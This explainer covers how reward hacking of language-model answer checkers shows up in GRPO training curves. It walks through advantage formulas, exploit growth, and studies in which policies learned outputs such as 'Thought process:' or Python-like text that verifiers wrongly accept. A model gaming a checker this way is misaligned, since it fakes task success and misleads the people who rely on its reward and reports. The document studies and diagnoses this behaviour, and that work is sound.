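# How Exploitation of Model-Based Verifiers Shows in the Training Curves of Reasoning Models

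## Reinforcement learning with a model as the answer checker

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Much of their skill in mathematics and code comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts problems with known answers, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and an optimiser makes the approved attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1.

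The checker, or verifier, can be a program with fixed comparison rules or a second language model. A language model can accept outputs that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer to 67% of the questions in a multi-subject test set. A model in training that happens to produce such an output earns full reward for it, and the metrics logged at every step start to change in unusual ways.

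### One training step

The language model being trained is called the policy. A training step starts with a batch of problems, each paired with a reference answer. For every problem, the policy samples a group of G responses, or rollouts, where G is often 8 or 16. Sampling is random, so the rollouts for one problem differ. The verifier compares each rollout with the reference answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

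The training algorithm then turns rewards into advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which underlies most open reasoning models, uses this formula:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of one rollout, m is the mean reward of the G rollouts for the same problem, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage A measures how much better the rollout scored than the others for that problem. If the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.

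In the last stage, the optimiser updates the policy's parameters. This makes tokens (the word fragments in a model's input and output) more probable if their rollout has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage. Most implementations limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and some penalise drift from the starting model. The updated policy then samples the next batch.

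Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. The formula does not depend on whether an accepted rollout is correct, so if one of the two accepted rollouts above is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one.

When the verifier accepts or rejects all eight rollouts, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if the verifier accepts k of G rollouts, the standard deviation of the rewards is s = √(k(G − k)) / G, and that s also scales the update for that problem. It is zero for a unanimous group and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split. Unanimous groups are common even without verifier error. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

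The amount of training in a step differs between runs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, sampled 256 rollouts per step (four for each of 64 problems). *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports 8,192 rollouts per sampling round (16 for each of 512 problems), with each round split into 16 updates.

### Why a model checks the answers

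A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a response, normalises the notation, and checks whether the result equals the reference answer as text, a number or a symbolic expression. An answer it accepts is almost certainly right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) measured a precision above 99% for three widely used implementations.

Rule-based verifiers reject some correct answers because their rules don't cover every equivalent form. For example, a geometry problem may have the reference answer 90°. A response that ends in 0.5π is correct, because both expressions denote a right angle, but a verifier without a rule for radians marks it wrong. Adding that rule still leaves other mismatches, such as "3 hours" against "180 minutes". Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers missed 14% of correct responses on average, and more when a stronger model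 wrote the responses.

One way around the problem is to change the questions. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer. For a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6, for instance, the model added that the answer has the form k − m√n and requested k + m + n, which is 19. This method suits short mathematical answers but is less useful in medicine or general science, where a correct answer may be a sentence, so developers who want to train in those fields have a strong reason to use a language model as the checker.

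Zhao and colleagues state the job of such a model-based verifier formally. It receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and it outputs YES or NO, which the training software converts into a reward of 1 or 0. A generative verifier writes a passage of text before its verdict, usually a short chain of reasoning, and in that passage it can convert 0.5π into degrees. (Zhao and colleagues use "generative" more loosely, for language-model judges in general.)

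A discriminative verifier outputs only the verdict. The main example is xVerify, a family of small models fine-tuned to judge answers. Huang and colleagues found xVerify much harder to fool with meaningless text than generative verifiers. They conjecture that this is because xVerify writes no intermediate reasoning that a phrase in the response could steer, and because its training concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones. They tested only two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify family.

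Hybrid verifiers check each response with rules first and pass only the responses that the rules reject to a model. In tests by Huang and colleagues on a fixed set of responses, this raised recall by about three points over rules alone and kept precision above 98%. But it gives no protection against outputs like "Thought process:", which can fool the model. The rules reject any response that lacks the right answer, so these outputs always reach the model.

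### What the curves measure

Engineers follow a run through a handful of numbers that they plot against the training step.

| Curve | Definition | What it takes to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward | Mean reward from the training verifier | Nothing extra |
| Reference reward | Mean reward that a more trusted checker gives the same rollouts | A second checker |
| Reward gap | Verifier reward minus reference reward | A second checker |
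| Held-out accuracy | Share of problems outside the training set that the policy solves | Separate problems and a trusted way to mark them |
| Response length | Mean number of tokens per rollout | Nothing extra |
| Entropy | Mean over token positions of −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens | Nothing extra |
| KL divergence | Mean over sampled tokens of q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where p is the token's probability under the policy and q its probability under the starting model | Nothing extra if the run uses a KL penalty; otherwise a copy of the starting model |
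| Spread of rewards within a group | s = √(k(G − k)) / G, for k accepted rollouts out of G | Nothing extra, though often only in summary form |

Entropy is low when the policy is nearly certain of each next token. A token position with one certain continuation contributes 0, and one with two equally likely continuations contributes 0.69. The KL formula uses sampled tokens to estimate the divergence. A token that has kept its original probability contributes 0, while one whose probability training has raised from 0.1 to 0.5 contributes 0.81.

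The metrics a run logs by default depend on the software. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual of a widely used open-source tool, lists reward, response length and entropy among the standard metrics. It also lists KL divergence, but the tool records it only when the KL penalty is on, and the penalty is off by default, so many ordinary runs have no KL curve. The tool's reward standard deviation covers the whole batch, so it mixes easy problems with hard ones. The closest metric to within-group spread is the fraction of rollouts whose group has zero spread. That fraction is the same whether the verifier accepted everything or rejected everything, so it can be interpreted only alongside the verifier reward.

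Reference reward takes more resources to obtain, and researchers obtain it in different ways. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint of a run, generated new responses and had GPT-4o mark them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks that have an exact verifier, which scores every rollout alongside the faulty verifier, so the gap between their scores is visible at every step.

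The gap has a blind spot. Write F for the false positive rate (the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts), N for the false negative rate (the share of correct responses that it rejects), and R for the reference reward. With rewards of 0 and 1,

gap = F × (1 − R) − N × R

If R is 0.6, F is 15% and N is 10%, the false positives and false negatives cancel and the gap is zero, even though the verifier accepts about one wrong answer in seven. Counting false positives directly avoids this problem when the reference checker marks individual rollouts.

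The default curves cannot replace a second checker, because a rising verifier reward is ambiguous. In training on rubrics, where a language model grades a response against a list of criteria, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the rise to both real improvement and growing exploitation of verifier errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a theorem about this ambiguity for a verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. If two runs have the same problems, verifier, algorithm and starting model, but all accepted responses are correct in the first and some are wrong in the second, the verifier still gives the same rewards in both. The policy therefore gets the same updates, and every logged quantity has the same distribution.

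The theorem treats every labelling of the accepted responses as possible, but in practice an engineer can rule some out by reading the rollouts. An engineer who finds page after page of "Thought process:" knows immediately that something is wrong, but is then acting as a second checker.

Held-out accuracy also brings in outside information, but overfitting to the training problems can confound it. *DAPO* used a rule-based verifier and integer answers, and still found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which it attributed to overfitting. A high verifier reward with disappointing held-out accuracy is therefore a reason to look for exploits, but only weak evidence of them.

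### Exploits and other causes of odd curves

An exploit is a type of output that the verifier accepts although it does not solve the task. Moya and colleagues define a hack as a single response with reward 1 and correctness 0. The recurring type matters more for training because the policy can reproduce a feature such as an opening phrase or an empty answer on many problems. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps also counts as a false positive, but most studies look only at the final answer.

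Random verifier error has no trigger and affects correct responses at one fixed rate, N, and wrong responses at another, F, whatever the response contains. A wrong response then earns an average reward of F and a correct one earns 1 − N. The difference, J = 1 − F − N, is the learning signal left after the algorithm subtracts the group mean. With F at 10% and N at 20%, J is 0.7, so learning should slow down but keep its direction. Egashira and colleagues add that random error rates stay constant throughout training, while the false positive rate of a verifier with a systematic flaw can climb as the policy learns to trigger the flaw. Random error does not always merely slow learning, however. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards of 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4, so a collapse does not prove that the policy exploited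 the verifier.

Optimiser instability can ruin a run even when the verifier is not the cause. One source of instability is a numerical mismatch: the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes updates run the same model but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing ordinary runs with runs in which the two probabilities agree exactly. The mismatch alone was enough to make training and validation reward fall together, whereas successful exploitation keeps the verifier reward high while true performance suffers. Engineers also watch gradient size for signs of instability, but it is less dependable here because in one GRPO run the reward was already falling well before the gradient spiked.

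A policy can also learn to write shorter or more uniform responses that are still correct. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) point out that reinforcement learning often shortens responses, especially early in training, without a length penalty or a loss of accuracy. Correct responses already tend to be shorter. For one small reasoning model on the MATH500 benchmark, they averaged 3,518 tokens, compared with 11,519 for incorrect ones, though harder problems probably account for part of the difference. Fatemi and colleagues also analysed the loss function of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is derived from, and showed that in its usual configuration positive rewards favour shorter responses and negative rewards favour longer ones. They explicitly distinguish this effect from reward hacking, because the policy does not bypass the problem.

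Responses can also become uniform without the model exploiting a verifier. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with a rule-based reward, entropy dropped quickly and some groups of responses were nearly identical. The paper traces this to the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. Raising that limit restored some of the variety.

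## How a rare false positive spreads through training

Suppose the policy cannot solve a problem. All eight of its rollouts are wrong, but the verifier accepts one by mistake. If the verifier had rejected all eight, the problem would have had no effect on the update. With one acceptance, the mean reward m is 0.125 and the standard deviation s is 0.33. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38.

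The exploit receives all the positive reinforcement from this problem, and the seven honest attempts each become slightly less likely. Updates like this are noisy even when the verifier is right. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one rollout in a group succeeds, the part of the update that makes responses more likely depends on that rollout rather than an average over several. If that rollout is an exploit, nothing else in the group counteracts it.

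The size of the advantage depends on how many other rollouts the verifier accepts. Fatemi and colleagues derive a closed form. With k acceptances in a group of G, an accepted rollout gets √((G − k)/k) and a rejected one gets −√(k/(G − k)). An exploit in a group where the verifier also accepts six other rollouts earns only +0.38, a seventh of what it earns alone. (The exact figures depend on the software. If it computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, a lone acceptance in eight gets +2.47 and the others get −0.35, the values in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).)

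This suggests that exploits take hold mainly on hard problems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this idea in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using language models as the only source of reward. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, either on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight tries, or on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and on the easy problems in none. An accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

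Dividing by s contributes to this difference. Bay and Yearick show that it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems, and that the Dr. GRPO variant, which omits the division, lacks this bias. Under Dr. GRPO, a lone accepted rollout in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an accepted rollout in an evenly split group. The ratio is 1.75, compared with 2.65 in standard GRPO, so the exploit is still favored on hard problems, but less strongly.

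### From one rollout to half the batch

A single large advantage changes the policy only a little. An exploit spreads because that change makes the policy produce the exploit more often, so the exploit earns more rewards in the next step.

This example uses hypothetical numbers. The verifier accepts one type of output, the exploit, 90% of the time and the policy's other outputs 41% of the time. The exploit's odds are its share of all rollouts divided by the share of all other outputs. If the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) grow each step by 0.1 times the difference in acceptance rates, or 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049, the odds rise by about 5% a step and double every 14 steps. An exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts has odds of 1 to 999, so it needs about ten doublings, or 141 steps, to make up half of all rollouts. If it starts at 1%, it needs about 94 steps.

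| Step | Exploit's share of rollouts | Expected number in a batch of 256 | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 3 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 11.8% | 30 | 0.47 |
| 141 | 50% | 128 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 94.8% | 243 | 0.87 |

The curve looks flat for the first hundred steps because the odds of the exploit double from a tiny base. By step 75, the exploit has raised the verifier reward by less than 0.02, while chance alone shifts the mean of 256 independent rollouts by about 0.03. The reward climbs from 0.47 to 0.87 between steps 100 and 200. The odds grow at the same rate at step 10 as at step 130, though an engineer would probably look for a cause near step 100, such as a bad batch or a change in the learning rate.

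Steady growth in log-odds comes from the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in which each type grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation for a version of GRPO in which a KL penalty limits each step. In the paper's equation for plain GRPO, the growth rate of the log-odds is also multiplied by x(1 − x), where x is the output's share, because the policy learns little from outputs it rarely samples. This factor is about 0.001 at a share of 0.1% and 0.25 at a share of 50%. Real curves may therefore be flatter at first than the example, and then steeper.

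The extra factor also makes the starting share matter more. In the example, starting at 1% instead of 0.1% shortens the wait by a third without the factor and by about nine-tenths with it. The runs of Lyu and colleagues fit the version with the factor better, because the wait in those runs was roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which the starting policy earned rewards from the exploit.

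An exploit cannot grow if the policy never samples it. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their policy before any training, and only 19 matched one of the 14 types of exploit they studied. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about one every 36 steps, and their control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. To study growth, they first had to mix the patterns into a short round of fine-tuning. When exploits are this rare, chance also affects growth. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found with coding rewards that hacking became dominant at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe.

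An exploit stops spreading when the verifier no longer accepts it more often than the rest of the group. Once one exploit fills most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches its own, and only an output that the verifier accepts even more often can still become more common. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits, and the initially more common one had the lower acceptance rate. That exploit spread first in all four runs, but the other had replaced it by step 300 in three of them. The main type of output in such a run can therefore change twice, and the second change may barely show in the verifier reward, which is already high.

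### Random error and Youden's index

Most theory about imperfect verifiers assumes random error, with a fixed false positive rate F and a fixed false negative rate N. An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on some feature of the response, as when a verifier accepts every response that opens with a certain phrase.

*Rate or Fate?*, from January 2026, analyzes how random verifier error affects GRPO. Its central quantity is the learning signal J = 1 − F − N, where F is the verifier's false positive rate and N is its false negative rate. This equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

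The derivation is short. Let R be the probability that the policy answers a given problem correctly. The mean reward is

m = R(1 − N) + (1 − R)F

On average, a correct response exceeds this mean by (1 − R)J and a wrong one falls short of it by R × J. After the division by s, their average advantages therefore differ by J/s. For a policy with one correct and one wrong way to answer, the update then changes R at the rate

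dR/dt = η × (J/s) × [R(1 − R)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor R(1 − R) appears twice. Training can compare correct with wrong responses only if the policy samples both, and a given change in the policy's parameters moves a probability near 0 or 1 very little.

Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether R rises or falls. If J is positive, R rises towards 1. If J is zero, R only drifts, and if J is negative, R falls until the policy gets everything wrong. A verifier with J = 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same accuracy. This is why the paper's title distinguishes the rate of learning from its fate. A KL penalty weakens this result because it pulls the policy back towards the starting model. R then settles at an intermediate value, and a lower J reduces final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

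Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on coding rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps on programming problems with unit tests, flipped the verdicts at random, and ran each setting five times. The base model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Held-out accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
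| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim about the final outcome has weaker support because the noisy settings were still behind when the runs ended and might have caught up with more training.

The two settings with J = 0.3 also ended 1.4 points apart. The formula for dR/dt explains this gap better than the convergence speeds late in training that Rad and colleagues point to, because those speeds favour the verifier without false negatives, which did worse. With about 87% of responses wrong at the start, the verifier with many false positives accepted roughly three-quarters of all responses, so s was about 0.44. The one with many false negatives accepted about 4%, so s was about 0.19, and dividing the same J by a smaller s gives a stronger push.

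Studies with other models also mostly show that random error slows learning without reversing it. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which researchers flipped a rule-based verifier's rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. They also cite a study with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, in which losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. This fits the theory's account of the KL penalty's effect.

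The theory treats each problem separately, as a choice among a few typical solution paths, and assumes small updates. The assumption that matters most here is that the verifier accepts every wrong path at the same rate, so no wrong path has an advantage over another. When J is positive, the equations predict that wrong responses spread evenly over all the wrong paths, which is the opposite of one exploit taking over.

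Real verifier errors are more structured than this. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight responses with rule-based verifiers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. At that correlation, eight rollouts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the shared problem, an effect Xin did not separate out. Clustered errors are also not necessarily exploitable, since the policy may have no way to produce more of them.

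### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check every answer to these sums, and they added errors to that checker. Their verifiers were therefore rule-based, although the trigger words described below imitate a known weakness of language-model judges. With the accurate checker, both models' reward rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9. The accurate checker also scored every rollout in the runs with faulty checkers, so the reference reward and the false positive rate are known for each step.

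The runs fell into a few patterns. In a delay, the reference reward lags behind the clean run but ends near it. In a plateau, it rises but levels off too low, and in a collapse it falls. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Clean run |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
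| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The results for random error match *Rate or Fate?* on the direction of learning. J was 0.5 in both random settings, and both models improved greatly. The results match less closely on the endpoint, because OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points below its clean run when the checker rejected half of the correct answers. That gap is a "delay" only if further training would have closed it.

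Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Almost no correct response earned a reward at first, so J was close to zero and the theory would predict little progress. But Qwen3 got around the rule by answering in Chinese, and OLMo3 did so by inserting repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. The false negative rate then fell, and accuracy began to rise.

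Systematic false positives train the policy to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned full reward, which left the policy little to learn from. The reference reward stopped rising but did not fall, because the policy still gave approximately correct answers.

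The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the policy started its response with the word and then reasoned much as before, mostly correctly. With "python", it began to write Python-like code followed by an output block containing an arbitrary number. It could not run the code, so the number was almost always wrong. In both cases the policy had learned a whole style of response along with the word.

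Accuracy in the "python" run fell to below 1%, which contradicts the theory of random error. That checker accepted every correct answer, so N was 0 and J was 1 − F, which cannot be negative. Under the theory, learning should therefore have slowed as F rose, but accuracy should never have fallen.

The likely reason is that J compares correct responses with wrong ones, while training can only shift the policy between ways of responding. At first, working through the sum earned a reward about one time in five, while writing code always earned one. The verifier accepted correct answers as often as code, but the policy could not yet produce correct answers reliably. The same thing happens in the growth example, where an output accepted 90% of the time competes with honest attempts accepted 41% of the time.

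### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse. They score the rollouts with the accurate checker, compute advantages from those scores, and average the advantages over the rollouts that contain the trigger. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout therefore has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong rollouts has −0.58. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others.

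They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final reference reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase whenever it added a number |
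| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in otherwise sound working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problems without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because the policy learned them along with correct reasoning. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start and tended to disappear if they were rare.

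The growth example suggests why "let me verify" disappeared even though the checker accepted every response that contained it. An exploit grows in proportion to its edge in acceptance rate over honest attempts, and that edge shrinks as honest attempts improve. When the policy solves 90% of the problems, even a trigger that always works has an edge of only 0.1. A common trigger can take over before then, but a rare one may not spread in time. On problems that stay too hard for the policy, the edge never shrinks, which fits the finding of Lyu and colleagues that exploits took hold only on hard problems.

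Another experiment supports this reading. Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in full collapse, and the Qwen3 run started to collapse and then recovered after about step 100. When it worked half of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and the curve was close to that of the clean run. Honest attempts can eventually be accepted more often than a trigger that works 50% or 80% of the time, but not more often than one that always works.

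All 51 phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training, so even the "rare" ones were about fifty times as common as the 0.1% exploit in the growth example. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens to exploits as scarce as those Lyu and colleagues counted in their untrained policy.

The same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse appeared with three random seeds, on the larger OLMo3-32B and under two other training algorithms. One of these, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by s, so exploits can take over without that step. The starting model mattered more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, and its curve resembled a clean run's. But when the checker accepted approximate answers, the same model collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, where the base models only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the faulty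 reward did not push it to improve because it could already give nearly correct answers.

Moya and colleagues offer a theory that does allow for exploits. Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, true accuracy is a(1 − h). It falls while the verifier reward rises whenever

a × dh/dt > (1 − h) × da/dt

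The left side is the accuracy the policy loses as exploits replace correct answers, and the right side is what it gains from the rise in acceptance. In this analysis, the growth of h has two sources. The first is proportional to h, because exploits contribute to the update according to how common they already are. The second depends on whether the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. If those changes favour correct responses instead, they can hold the exploits back.

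The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start can therefore decide the outcome. In simulations where this share was 10%, verifier reward and accuracy rose together. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with a rule-based verifier that checked only the last two digits of an answer. They first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

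Their equations describe idealised training on the raw reward, without GRPO's comparison within groups. Gupta and Joshi think the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under group comparison.

### Why fewer errors can do more harm

A low error rate at the start of training does little to prevent an exploit. Qwen3-1.7B lost 3.4 points of accuracy when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but it lost 85 points with the "python" trigger, even though that checker made very few errors at first.

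Egashira and colleagues also varied the error rate while keeping the type of error similar. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right value in either direction, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker accepted half the range of wrong answers, so it began with fewer false positives. Its false positive rate still rose to nearly 1, and the policies ended up with a lower reference reward, especially OLMo3-7B. They attribute this to the one-sided error pushing the policy towards overestimates or underestimates. With a two-sided range, the right answer is in the middle of what the checker accepts, so aiming for it remains the safest way to earn a reward.

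The same thing can happen with real model-based verifiers. Lyu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a version fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on a fixed test (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems (13% for the original) and the words "Thought process:" to 61% (37% for the original). In training runs with the same starting policies and hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three. Huang and colleagues had earlier seen the same difference in their own training runs. Fine-tuning reduced errors on ordinary answers, which make up nearly all of a fixed test, but made the verifier more likely to accept a few strings that a policy can learn to repeat.

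## Verifier reward rises while true accuracy stalls or falls

The most direct sign of exploitation is that the verifier reward keeps rising while the policy's true accuracy levels off or drops. This happens when an exploit spreads.

### How reward can rise as accuracy falls

The formula for the mean reward under random error also holds at any single moment of an exploited run. With R for the share of correct rollouts, F for the false positive rate and T for the true positive rate (1 − N), it reads

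verifier reward = R × T + (1 − R) × F

The table applies this formula to two moments in a hypothetical run where T stays at 0.92.

| Per 1,000 rollouts | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 450 |
| Correct and accepted | 460 | 414 |
| Wrong | 500 | 550 |
| Wrong and accepted | 10 | 275 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 50% |
| Verifier reward | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Reward gap | −0.03 | +0.24 |

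Accuracy fell by 5 points while the verifier reward rose by 22. The share of accepted rollouts that were wrong rose from 2% early in the run to 40% later.

The false positive rate can rise like this even if the verifier never changes, because it is an average over whichever wrong responses the policy writes. Suppose the verifier accepts 2% of honest mistakes and 90% of exploits. The late column then corresponds to 300 exploits and 250 honest mistakes. Compared with the early column, the exploits have replaced 250 responses that would have been wrong anyway and 50 that would have been correct. If they had replaced only wrong responses, accuracy would have stalled instead of falling.

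Far fewer exploits can hide the same loss of accuracy. With accuracy at 45%, about 50 exploits per 1,000 rollouts would keep the verifier reward flat at 0.47, and an engineer might conclude that the policy had merely stopped improving.

The optimiser is also designed to raise the verifier reward. Moya and colleagues point out that in idealised training, where each update follows the exact gradient of that reward, the reward can never fall. Accuracy still can, and their condition for this can hold at one stage of a run and fail at another, so accuracy may dip and recover while the reward rises throughout.

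Changes in the gap between verifier reward and true accuracy are better evidence of exploitation than the gap's initial size. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. If those rates stayed fixed, the gap would fall from +0.09 at 50% accuracy to −0.06 at 80% as the policy improved. Another model they cite, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which gives a gap of −0.19 at 50% accuracy. If the gap rises while accuracy holds steady or improves, either the false positive rate has risen or the false negative rate has fallen. A fall in false negatives is harmless, since it can mean that the policy has learned to write answers in a form the verifier recognises. Its effect is also limited, because eliminating all of the MATH-500 verifier's false negatives at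 50% accuracy would add only 0.08 to the gap.

Several experiments with other rewards also show accuracy stalling. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) rewarded a policy directly with the scores of a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. Those scores rose while the scores from a verifier stayed flat. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an even simpler case, in which a model of about one billion parameters trained for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics with a rule-based reward for correct formatting alone. It formatted 97% of its responses correctly, so its reward was almost at the maximum, but its accuracy improved only a third as much as it did when an exact checker supplied the reward. Accuracy can therefore improve somewhat even when the reward does not measure it.

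A lenient verifier does not always make verifier reward and true accuracy diverge. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined coding rewards from test suites that let some faulty programs pass. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of the three families of runs, and in one it shrank slightly. Still, close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs. The paper attributes the lack of growth to a positive J, which means the tests accepted correct programs at a higher rate than wrong ones. A positive J cannot fully explain the result, because J was also positive at the start of the "python" runs that collapsed. The policy may also have lacked a reliable way to write faulty programs that passed.

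### Three exploited runs and a control

The most detailed evidence on model-based verifiers comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, later retitled *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR math dataset, using 1,024 problems per iteration, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. One run used rules alone to verify answers, and the others used hybrid verifiers.

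The main comparison is between two hybrid verifiers, one built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the other on its fine-tuned version, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Huang and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version on about 20,000 of the original model's own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. Lyu and colleagues later retested both models. On a fixed set of responses to DeepScaleR problems, the two hybrids were nearly equal. The hybrid with the original model had 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall, and the hybrid with the fine-tuned model had 98.3% and 97.3%.

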